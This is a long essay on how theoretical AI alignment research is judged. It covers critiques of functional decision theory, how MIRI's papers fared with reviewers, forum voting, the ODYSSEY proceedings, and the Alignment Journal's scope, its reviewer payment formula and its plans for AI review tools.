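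Garrabrant and colleagues presented a short version of the work at the 2017 TARK conference. At the 2023 conference, Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer used related ideas in a theory of how reasoners with limited computing power should make decisions. This is some evidence of outside use, because Conitzer is an established computer scientist who doesn't need MIRI's approval, though Demski had worked on MIRI's earlier papers.

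### Functional decision theory

Outside experts assessed MIRI's work on decision theory more publicly. That work began from Newcomb's problem, which philosophers have argued about since 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the closed one. Yesterday a predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in the closed box only if she expected you to take only that box.

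| | She predicted one box | She predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| You take the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theorists consider only what your choice can cause. They take both boxes because the money is already in place and taking both gives you $1,000 more in either case. Evidential decision theorists treat the choice as evidence. They take one box because people who do so get $990,000 on average, while people who take both get $11,000.

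In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Soares proposed a third approach in *Functional Decision Theory*. A functional decision theorist treats a decision as the output of a procedure and asks what would follow if that procedure gave a different output. If the predictor worked out what you would do by running the same procedure, a different output would also have changed her prediction, so on this view you should take one box.

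Functional decision theory sometimes disagrees with evidential decision theory. Suppose an honest predictor sends you a letter demanding $1,000. She sends it only if either your house has no termites and you will pay, or it has termites and you won't. Paying would be good evidence that the house has no termites, so evidential decision theorists pay. Functional decision theorists refuse, because the output of their decision procedure can't affect whether the house has termites.

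In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz published most of the referee report he had written on the paper for a philosophy journal. He had recommended major revisions and resubmission, but the editors rejected the paper, which had already been through one round of review. Schwarz separates his reasons for thinking the theory wrong from his reasons for not recommending publication. He says he is rarely convinced by the papers he reads and doesn't regard that as grounds for rejection.

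Schwarz thinks the theory is wrong mainly because of a blackmail case. You can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, and nobody will ever blackmail you again. Under the theory, you should refuse, because people who would refuse are less likely to face blackmail. Schwarz finds this insane, since you are already being blackmailed. He admits that neither side can prove its view from premises the other accepts.

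His reasons as a referee were different. He thought the paper made a significant point but was unclear about what the reader should imagine. In some passages the reader is meant to suppose that they take one box, and in others that the theory recommends taking one box. He also complained that Yudkowsky and Soares ignored similar proposals by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier, and criticised rival theories without engaging with their best versions.

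A deeper problem is that applying the theory requires supposing something mathematically impossible. If your procedure outputs "one box", then "it outputs both" is as false as 2 + 2 = 5. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so it would follow that the closed box is empty and also contains a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no account of how such suppositions should work. A June 2026 essay, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, still raises the same objection.

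William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, presents a case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. Long ago, a predictor who is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases simulated you, and she put the bomb in the left box only if she expected you to take the right one. She left a note saying that she expected this and put the bomb there. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box, even though you will burn to death. MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must recommend the better outcome when you know for certain what each choice will bring.

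In a comment on MacAskill's post, Demski replied that one should judge a policy before knowing which situation will arise. If the predictor's simulation also saw the note, someone who would always go left meets a real bomb, and dies, in only one case in 10²⁴, while someone who would always go right pays $100 every time. Always going left is better on average unless you value your life at more than $10²⁶. MacAskill answers that you aren't choosing a policy, because the bomb is in front of you. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are asking which procedure it would be good to have, whereas the older theories are about which act is right, so it is odd to treat their theory as a rival to the older ones.

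MacAskill also doubted that there is always a fact about whether two machines run the same procedure. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign exactly where ours shows none. If the sign means "negative" there, the two calculators compute different things, but if it means "positive", they compute the same thing in different notation. Demski replied that the theory's vagueness was partly deliberate, because MIRI meant the name to cover several more precise theories.

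### Why one paper got in

The *Journal of Philosophy*, among the most respected in the subject, accepted another paper on the same theory. MIRI announced the acceptance in its *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019), and the paper appeared the next year as Levinstein and Soares (2020), *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Ben Levinstein is an academic philosopher. MIRI had written in *New paper* (2017) that he and Soares would present it at the Formal Epistemology Workshop, so they had a chance to hear from critics in the field more than two years before the journal accepted it.

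The paper starts from a puzzle that causal decision theorists already took seriously. You meet Death in Damascus, and he tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. Yesterday he made an infallible prediction of whether you would stay or flee to Aleppo, and he will be waiting in the city he predicted. You value your life at $1,000, and fleeing costs $1. If you are sure you will stay, you expect Death in Damascus and would rather flee, but if you are sure you will flee, you expect him in Aleppo and would rather stay.

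James Joyce, a leading causal theorist, says you should adjust your confidence until neither choice looks better. Let p be the probability that you stay in Damascus, which is also the probability that Death is there. Staying is worth 1,000(1 − p) and fleeing is worth 1,000p − 1, so they are equal when p = 0.5005. If you then choose at random with that probability, you flee almost half the time, pay your dollar and die anyway. A functional decision theorist stays because, as Levinstein and Soares point out, Death is always where you are and the dollar buys nothing.

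They also cite Gauthier and other philosophers who had similar ideas. They say early on that a full version of the theory needs an account of impossible suppositions and of when two procedures are similar, but they leave both problems for later work. The paper thus addressed several of the complaints in Schwarz's report, but it did not solve the problem that he and MacAskill considered deepest, and it kept the recommendations they considered wrong.

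Better writing and scholarship probably helped, but one pair of papers can't show how much, especially since different journals and referees judged them. In the NeurIPS experiments, two committees with the same instructions often disagreed about whether to accept the same paper, and Schwarz notes that leading philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. He thought the rejected paper could have been published with more revision, and he denied that the editors rejected it because its authors were outsiders.

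### Joining an existing question

Some agent foundations results reached established venues by answering questions that researchers there already had. In game theory, players who learn about one another from experience will approach a Nash equilibrium if each initially gives some probability to what the others will actually do. Economists call this condition a grain of truth. It is hard to guarantee because each player's best strategy depends on the others' strategies, and every player must consider all of those strategies possible. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein constructed a large class of strategies that meets this condition and published the result at the 2016 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Soares expected outside reviewers to like this paper better than the ones on Open Philanthropy's list, and gave it at least a 40% chance of a good review.

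A more recent example concerns whether a capable agent must have a model of the world. The cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it, while the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that robots could do without such models. In a paper at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved a version of Conant and Ashby's claim, that an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate model of what causes what.

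Richens, Everitt and two colleagues followed this with a theorem at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. Their proof shows how to extract an agent's model of its environment from its choices. For example, if pressing a button opens a door 30% of the time, an observer can ask the agent to press it 100 times and let it choose between two goals, that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. A competent agent chooses whichever is more likely. As k rises past about 30, the agent switches from the second goal to the first, so the observer can infer that the probability is about 30%. The estimate improves as the agent becomes more reliable and can handle longer goals. An agent that pursues only immediate goals need not have such a model.

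Machine learning referees could judge this theorem because it uses their field's standard description of an environment and bears on an old argument in that field. They didn't need to believe that advanced AI is dangerous. Richens and Everitt worked at a leading AI laboratory, so their case is poor evidence of how the same conference would treat an unknown researcher.

### Wrong, unclear or unimportant

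Reviewers of agent foundations research often mix three complaints that have different remedies: that the work is wrong, that it is unclear, and that it doesn't matter.

| Complaint | Example | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| A proof has a gap | The lemma on delayed computations | A corrected proof |
| A standard method would do | Weighting forecasters by past success | A case where that method fails |
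| The work ignores earlier authors | Fisher and Gauthier | Citation and comparison |
| The central claim is ambiguous | What a functional decision theorist should suppose | Rewriting |
| The theory lacks an essential part | Reasoning from impossible suppositions | New mathematics |
| The theory gives bad advice | Blackmail and Bomb | Nothing both sides accept so far |
| The result won't make AI safer | The advisers' doubts about proofs | Evidence about how AI systems work |

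Researchers could have dealt with the first four complaints before publication if a critical outsider had read their drafts. MIRI lost a good deal of credibility over those complaints, which it could have kept with fairly little effort. For example, the reviewer who complained about a paper's missing references also thought that the researchers knew the literature and that existing notation would have served them perfectly well.

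Clearer writing can also help with the last complaint, but only partly. One adviser found "Inductive Coherence" better written than most conference submissions, but noted that it didn't mention safety and that MIRI's blog post barely explained the connection. A clearer account of the motive would have given the advisers a definite argument to accept or reject, though the argument could still have been wrong.

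### Whether outsiders misjudge relevance

The four advisers Open Philanthropy asked about the relevance of agent foundations shared the worry about advanced AI, so a lack of concern doesn't explain their doubts. All four had just written a paper on AI safety problems, as MIRI itself mentioned. Defenders of agent foundations can argue that outsiders undervalue it because they don't share the worry, and this may explain some of the professors' boredom.

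A better version of the reply is that judging relevance takes years of thought about this particular problem. Open Philanthropy observed that Christiano had thought about it longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. But he had also collaborated with MIRI, and Li's study of grant committees suggests that such closeness can both improve judgement and bias it. We can't tell from one person which effect explains his optimism.

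Before the review, Yudkowsky made a more radical argument in an email that Soares published. He expected the ideas that eventually make AI safe to have cores so simple that a reviewer would think "Oh I could have thought of that." He thought that progress for now meant seeing a problem clearly, and that a difficult proof was often a sign of confusion. This is a reasonable warning against rewarding difficulty for its own sake, but it also makes criticism too easy to dismiss, since reviewers would find a trivial idea just as unimpressive as a profound one. Someone who takes this view needs another way to tell profound ideas from trivial ones, such as showing that competent people kept making a mistake until they heard the idea.

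Soares's account of the disagreement is more useful because it identifies what each side expected. He agreed with the advisers that researchers probably wouldn't understand in a principled way how the first AI systems to surpass humans reason. But he thought that making such systems safe without that understanding would be much harder than the advisers expected, and that basic research had a better chance of changing which kind of AI came first. One adviser's example of work that would help was an improvement in reinforcement learning that corrected a common algorithm's tendency to overestimate how good its situation was. Soares didn't object to that research but expected other people to do it anyway.

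A referee can't settle those forecasts by reading a theorem, but events have partly settled one of them. Companies have built today's most capable systems with deep learning, the case in which the advisers thought MIRI's agenda was least likely to help, and nobody has replaced deep learning with a design that follows from agent foundations. It is still unclear whether deep learning systems can be made safe without the missing theory.

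MIRI also became less confident. In late 2020 it said that a separate line of research, which it had begun in 2017 and mostly kept private, had largely failed. In January 2024 it made public communication and policy its priorities because it thought AI was advancing too quickly for alignment research to succeed in time. That June its agent foundations researchers left to continue independently. MIRI's concern about time was close to what Open Philanthropy's advisers had said about short timelines in 2016. It had not decided that logical induction was mistaken or that the research questions were bad ones.

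## Review systems built for theoretical alignment research

Open Philanthropy commissioned its 2016 reviews to help with a single grant. Alignment researchers have since built lasting systems for judging their own work. They started with an online forum in 2018, then added conference proceedings after a 2024 meeting and a journal that opened to all authors in October 2026.

### Votes and comments on the Alignment Forum

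The Alignment Forum is a website for technical research on AI alignment. According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*, it replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from around 2015, and launched officially on 29 October 2018. The founders wanted to coordinate researchers from many organisations with very different approaches. In a statement quoted there, they said they might have invested in a conference or journal two decades earlier. They chose a forum because they expected it to review work faster and more thoroughly.

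Anyone can read the Alignment Forum, but only approved members can post there directly. Their posts also appear on LessWrong, a larger public forum where anyone with an account can comment. The two sites count votes separately. For example, the post *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) has a score of 416 on LessWrong and 137 on the Alignment Forum. A user's vote gains weight as others upvote their writing, so authors the community already likes have the most influence over what it reads.

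At its best, public forum discussion produces very good criticism. MacAskill published a critique of functional decision theory on LessWrong in 2019, and Demski answered it point by point in the comments. No editor had to find a referee, and anyone can still read both sides.

The organisers of the Alignment Journal think this is unusual. In an April 2026 plan for the journal, they wrote that a few papers on forums attract deep scrutiny but that experts rarely examine any except the most popular. They were promoting a rival venue and gave no figures. Still, the complaint is plausible, because nobody on a forum has to read a particular post, and a long proof with few votes soon drops out of sight. Votes also don't show whether the voters checked the proof or just liked the introduction. The reviewer who found the gaps in MIRI's lemma about delayed computations read the paper because Open Philanthropy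 had asked for a review.

### LessWrong's yearly review

LessWrong partly makes up for this with a yearly review. Each winter, users nominate posts from the previous calendar year, review how well they have held up, and vote on them. The delay gives people time to find out whether they ever used an idea. A prediction market linked from evhub's post put its chance of reaching the top fifty posts of 2025 at 25%. Traders evidently didn't think a high score would guarantee a place, although such markets often have few traders.

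The review is similar to testing a field's early judgements against its later ones, and LessWrong already has both sets of votes. But the later votes aren't independent, since voters can see the original score. A year is also a short time in theoretical work. Lucas's counterexample to the conjecture about stable sets came 23 years after von Neumann and Morgenstern's book.

### Paid reviews at ODYSSEY

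ILIAD is a conference series on mathematical approaches to alignment. About 120 people attended the first meeting, in Berkeley, California, in August and September 2024. The organisers asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two others, assigned at random, and later published nine papers. ILIAD (2025) reports that enough people submitted papers and that the quality was good overall, but that reviewers often had to judge work outside their expertise. The organisers also struggled to apply a consistent standard, and the issue took more than eight months to complete.

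Editors at the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) also found that when editors assign all their reviewers at once, they tend to get whoever is available rather than whoever knows the subject. This was part of the reason the journal gave up its single yearly deadline in October 2026.

ILIAD's organisers also justified their plans by saying that a conference followed by a journal had helped to start or speed up fields such as game theory and cybernetics. Neither field is a good precedent. Game theorists did their most important early work decades before they had a specialist journal, and cybernetics declined even though it had both conferences and a journal.

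The organisers of the 2025 ODYSSEY conference promised reviewers of its proceedings $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, whether or not it favoured the paper. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a reviewer abstract, a short public guide to the paper's strengths, limits and audience. According to the Alignment Journal's plan, this cost about $850 a paper, for an average of 2.5 reviews at $300 each plus $100 for the abstract. If every reviewer earned at least $200, editors must have rated about half of the reviews excellent, so the bonus didn't do much to single out the best ones.

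The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to reply to authors' responses. The organisers suspect that payment should depend on the whole conversation, although they note that the conference deadline may explain the quick first reports. When they wrote this, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked them about the scheme. They also had no unpaid group for comparison, so ODYSSEY can't show whether the money improved the reviews.

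### What reviewer abstracts tell a reader

The suggested length for ODYSSEY's reviewer abstracts was 150 to 500 words. Reviewers were asked to leave out any overall verdict and to describe a deficiency rather than simply call something weak. The organisers published three of the abstracts as examples.

One review concerns a paper by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson on when a very wide neural network with random weights behaves like a random function. The activation function, the rule each artificial neuron applies to its input, must be nonlinear and average zero when the input follows a standard bell curve. The common choice max(0, x) fails because it averages about 0.4, but subtracting that average fixes the problem. Dunbar and Aaronson propose such networks as a test case for a conjecture about how far people can hope to understand AI systems. The anonymous reviewer added that the main result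 is a fairly straightforward but useful extension of known ones, which an outsider couldn't have learned from the authors' own abstract.

Daniel Herrmann signed a more critical review, of a paper by Demski. Demski proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that follows updateless decision theory, a relative of functional decision theory, would never prefer to modify itself. Herrmann warns that the theorems need strong assumptions, that readers who want new mathematics may find the proofs anticlimactic, and that the framework suits updateless theories better than their rivals. But Herrmann thinks Demski's definition of a fair decision problem could be more widely useful. Most ways of comparing decision theories assume an answer to the question in dispute, and an agreed definition of fairness might avoid that.

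The third paper, by Aryeh Brill, presents a model in which an AI system's general abilities appear abruptly once the system passes a certain size. In the reviewer abstract, Rif Saurous points out that the paper doesn't explain why this happens, and that it is unclear which parameter values are realistic.

An outsider learns much more from these guides than that a paper passed review. But none of the three says whether a reviewer checked the proofs, which would take only one sentence to add. The organisers had worried that authors and reviewers would quarrel over the wording, but there was very little conflict, perhaps because the reviewers were fair or perhaps because they were gentle.

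### Who runs the Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal grew out of these proceedings. Its managing editors are Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, and Dan MacKinlay, who used to work at Australia's national science agency. According to the journal's announcement of its organisation and scope, eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions. For each paper, they usually recruit another editor to lead the review, and the full board hears appeals.

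The senior editors include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe, the Stanford engineering professor Benjamin Van Roy, and Vanessa Kosoy, a former research associate at MIRI. The seven advisers include Christiano, Conitzer and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026. Advisers don't normally handle papers, but one who agrees to act as ombudsman can hear complaints against the editors. Several of these people made their reputations outside alignment research, so their names give the journal some legitimacy immediately, but they will give it credibility only if the editors reject papers that alignment researchers like.

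The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the journal's first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added some support, and NTT Research contributed in kind. The journal belongs for now to the non-profit Principles of Intelligence, but the journal's organisers expect to make it independent.

### What the journal accepts

The journal requires papers to be correct, insightful and valuable. Correctness covers methods and arguments as well as proofs, and authors must state any serious caveats prominently. A good synthesis may count as insightful even without a new result. Value is the most demanding standard, since a paper should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now.

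Because these criteria are separate, referees can agree that a theorem is true even if, like the NeurIPS committees, they disagree about its importance. A referee could make a judgement of value easier to check by naming the readers who need the paper and saying what those readers would do differently after reading it.

The Alignment Journal also asks for claims that would still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. A paper reporting only that one company's chatbot lied in 12% of tests would not meet this requirement, because few people will care about that chatbot in two years. A theorem can meet it, and so can a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong".

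One of the first papers under review, *Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents*, makes this kind of claim. It concerns a panel of AI reviewers that must approve another AI system's plans. Suppose a plan changes a company's profits by x and its safety by y, and the owner wants x + y to rise. One reviewer approves whenever 2x − y is positive, and another whenever 2y − x is positive. Each will approve some bad plans. For example, the first accepts x = 1 and y = −3, which leaves the owner worse off by 2. But if both approve, both expressions are positive, and so is their sum:

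(2x − y) + (2y − x) = x + y.

A unanimous panel can therefore be safe even when neither reviewer shares the owner's goals. The paper gives an exact condition for this, which also covers owners who are willing to ignore a few disapprovals. The condition doesn't depend on any existing AI system. A referee can check the algebra, but it is less clear whether anyone could discover the goals of real AI reviewers.

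This example suggests that the test selects for generality rather than importance, since a theorem about agents that nobody will ever build would easily pass it.

The editors particularly want negative results, such as impossibility theorems, refutations of published work and attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the author can state. Publishing these would let the field discard an idea once instead of repeatedly. Authors usually have little to gain from writing up a failure, so the prospect of a citable publication may encourage them to do so.

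The Alignment Journal's editors reject some kinds of paper without review, including benchmark papers, surveys without deep synthesis, position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and reports of findings from inside a model that make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. Shannon wanted to narrow information theory in a similar way in 1956. Like his colleagues, the journal's referees share a standard for theorems, but their standard for conceptual arguments is less definite.

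### What reviewers earn

The April 2026 plan for the Alignment Journal includes a sample formula for paying reviewers. For a paper of p pages, not counting appendices, a reviewer would earn, in dollars,

q(100 + 20p) + 100w + 300a.

Here q is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise, w is the number of weeks the review is submitted before a four-week deadline, and a is 1 if the reviewer also writes the reviewer abstract and 0 otherwise. The base payment for a 20-page paper is $500.

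| Review of a 20-page paper | Calculation | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, on the deadline | 500 | $500 |
| Standard, one week early | 500 + 100 | $600 |
| Excellent, on the deadline | 2 × 500 | $1,000 |
| Excellent, two weeks early, with reviewer abstract | 2 × 500 + 200 + 300 | $1,500 |

The formula rewards care more than speed. An excellent review of this paper earns an extra $500, as much as finishing five weeks early would, so a reviewer who needs all four weeks to do the job well should take them. The formula also gives reviewers a slight incentive to favour acceptance, because one of them can earn $300 for writing a reviewer abstract only if the journal publishes the paper. If two reviewers are equally likely to write it, acceptance is worth an average of $150 to each. The editors could remove this incentive by paying the same amount for a summary of a rejected paper, written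 for its authors.

The organisers think it reasonable to spend an average of about $3,000 per paper on reviewers. They estimate that a typical research paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so reviewing would add between 1.5% and 6% to the cost.

### Anonymous reviewers and public papers

The plan keeps the discussion between authors and reviewers private, and reviewers remain anonymous during it. If the journal accepts a paper, it will publish the reviewers' names by default, and reviewers may also sign the reviewer abstract. If it rejects the paper, their names stay secret. This gives reviewers a reason to be careful about accepting papers but not about rejecting them. The organisers acknowledge that a reviewer could unjustly get a good paper rejected without anyone finding out.

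Authors who submit to the Alignment Journal are not anonymous, because each submission must already be online under their names. The journal also lists papers while they are under review, so that researchers anywhere can nominate themselves as reviewers. Readers will therefore be able to work out that a paper was rejected or withdrawn. The organisers recognise that this may discourage some authors, but the comments they received were mostly in favour.

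Authors who can't agree with the reviewers and editors on the wording of the reviewer abstract can withdraw the paper. This protects them from having an unfair summary permanently attached to their work. It also means every published summary is one the authors could tolerate.

### The journal's first weeks

On 22 October 2026, *The Alignment Journal* announced that anyone could now submit a paper (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026). Its homepage that day listed four papers under review and none published. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three. The papers may have only just arrived, so the shortfall doesn't necessarily mean recruitment was slow.

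By early December the journal had been open to everyone for about six weeks, which is too short to judge its acceptance rate or speed. Riedel hopes eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, but expected it to take longer at first.

One of the four papers extends the theorem by Richens, Everitt and colleagues on extracting an agent's model of its environment from its choices. That theorem assumed the agent never acts randomly and can observe its whole environment. The new paper removes both assumptions and shows that somewhat less capable agents must also have such a model. This much work building on a theorem is better evidence of its importance than a referee's opinion, though that evidence also depends on other people wanting to use the extension.

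### Disputes about philosophy, money and audience

A reader of the first announcement argued that most of the main questions in alignment are philosophical, and asked whether the journal would accept speculative work that was unclear even to its author. Riedel replied that the journal could review a subject well only if it had a good editor for it. Riedel also thought it was risky for a new technical journal to publish in fields with less objective criteria, because seeming even slightly soft could hurt it early on. But Riedel saw no point in starting a journal that excluded the work that matters, and asked for examples of philosophy papers it should publish.

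The scope the editors later announced includes decision theory and moral philosophy, and one senior editor, Seth Lazar, is a philosopher. But the journal still has no place for exploratory essays that aren't yet precise enough to be wrong. This seems right for a journal, since a referee has little to test in such an essay. New definitions often begin as vague ideas, though, so the field will need the forum for those.

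The Alignment Journal's organisers themselves raised most of the objections to paying reviewers. Academics elsewhere may see the payments as another way for researchers to pocket charitable money, editors may favour their friends, and reviewers may resent an editor who calls their work merely standard. Some reviewers can't accept payment, including foreign students on certain visas and most reviewers at government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. The organisers offer to donate these reviewers' fees to charity. They regard the scheme as an experiment that they will change or abandon if it has bad effects. They had not settled a conflict-of-interest policy when they published the plan. The journal needs one more than most journals do because its editors can double a reviewer's fee.

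Money from AI companies would be a more serious problem. Riedel said the journal shouldn't take it because of the risk of bias and the appearance of bias, although gifts from individual employees might be acceptable. The journal already has ties to AI companies through Van Roy, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, and Tsimerman, who works on safety at OpenAI.

Another reader said that the first announcement seemed to address people on LessWrong rather than academics, and gave examples of its jargon. Riedel answered that this was just how the organisers tended to talk, and promised more conventional language. The wording is easy to change, but the journal's rule against publishing the same work in another journal or conference affects outsiders more. Levinstein and Soares published *Cheating Death in Damascus* in a journal that philosophers read, and fewer philosophers would probably have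 noticed it in the Alignment Journal. Formal epistemologists avoided this problem by publishing mainly in existing philosophy journals. Alignment theorists could do the same with work that bears on another discipline's questions, and use their own journal for papers that don't suit any other.

### What machine-checked proofs leave to reviewers

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version of the proof in Lean, a widely used proof assistant, was ready the next day. OpenAI published both versions later that month.

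Checking proofs with software is very useful to a small theoretical field. Game theorists at Princeton gained credibility partly because mathematicians there could check their proofs. A field that lacks such colleagues can now use software instead. An outsider who trusts Lean can accept that a theorem follows from its definitions, regardless of who wrote the proof or who their friends are. Checking MIRI's lemma about delayed computations this way would have exposed its gap.

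Definitions can still contain mistakes. Suppose an author defines a "dependable" agent as one that always finishes its task and always stops immediately when told to, and then proves that every dependable agent is safe. If somebody might tell the agent to stop before the task is done, no agent can be dependable. The theorem is then true only because there are no dependable agents, and Lean would accept it. A referee could guard against this by asking the author for a machine-checked example of an agent that meets the definition.

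The English description of a theorem can also overstate the formal version, so somebody has to compare the two. Logical induction guarantees good behaviour only in the long run, but a careless abstract could make it sound like a guarantee about a real system next week. In some disputes, a proof assistant has nothing to check because nobody has written the mathematics. Functional decision theorists, for example, still lack an account of how to reason from impossible suppositions.

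Correct theorems will also become more common as proofs become easier to produce. If AI allows each author to submit five sound papers a year instead of one, editors will have to choose among five times as many, and they won't be able to use correctness to decide. A long, correct proof used to be evidence that a competent person had thought hard about a problem, but it no longer reliably is. The Alignment Journal requires proofs to be correct but doesn't require a machine-checked version. If it asked for one wherever practical, its paid reviewers could spend more time on definitions and importance.

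### The journal's plans for AI tools

Authors and reviewers for the Alignment Journal may use AI freely but remain responsible for what they submit. The journal's organisers are mainly interested in tools that authors and reviewers could not easily set up themselves. Their first priority is software that checks new submissions for errors before an editor sends them to reviewers. It would flag only problems that an editor can confirm by reading a paragraph or two. If it proves reliable, it might later return flagged papers to their authors automatically, with an explanation and an invitation to resubmit.

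They also want AI to help find reviewers. Existing software mostly uses the papers researchers cite to judge whether they work on similar subjects, so two groups that study the same problem in different words and never cite each other will look unrelated. A language model may detect that a logician and an alignment theorist are working on the same question, and an editor can ignore a bad suggestion. This could reduce the field's insularity more than any other tool in the plan, because it would help editors reach outsiders whom nobody in the field knows.

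The journal may also buy AI-written reports on each paper from commercial services, for about $30 each. Reviewers would see the AI report only after submitting their own, so that it doesn't influence their first opinion. The plan describes a 2026 trial at the AAAI conference in which participants rated AI reviews above human ones for finding technical errors, but often complained that the AI reviews were weak on novelty and significance.

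Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Xiaoli Xu propose a more distant possibility, in which authors and reviewers try to convince an AI arbitrator instead of each other. They argue that deciding a dispute is easier than reviewing a paper from scratch, because both sides have already set out their arguments. The Alignment Journal's organisers find this more promising for disputes about facts than for disputes about importance, where experts often rely on experience they can't put into words. An arbitrator might have settled whether a 2013 theorem already covered part of MIRI's result on delayed computations. It would have had more trouble with Schwarz's blackmail case, which doesn't depend on a fact of this kind.

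The journal will receive too few papers for reliable statistics on any of these tools, so the organisers plan to check the output by hand, which is feasible while the journal is small. For instance, if they offer reviewers AI feedback on their draft reports, an editor could read the feedback first.
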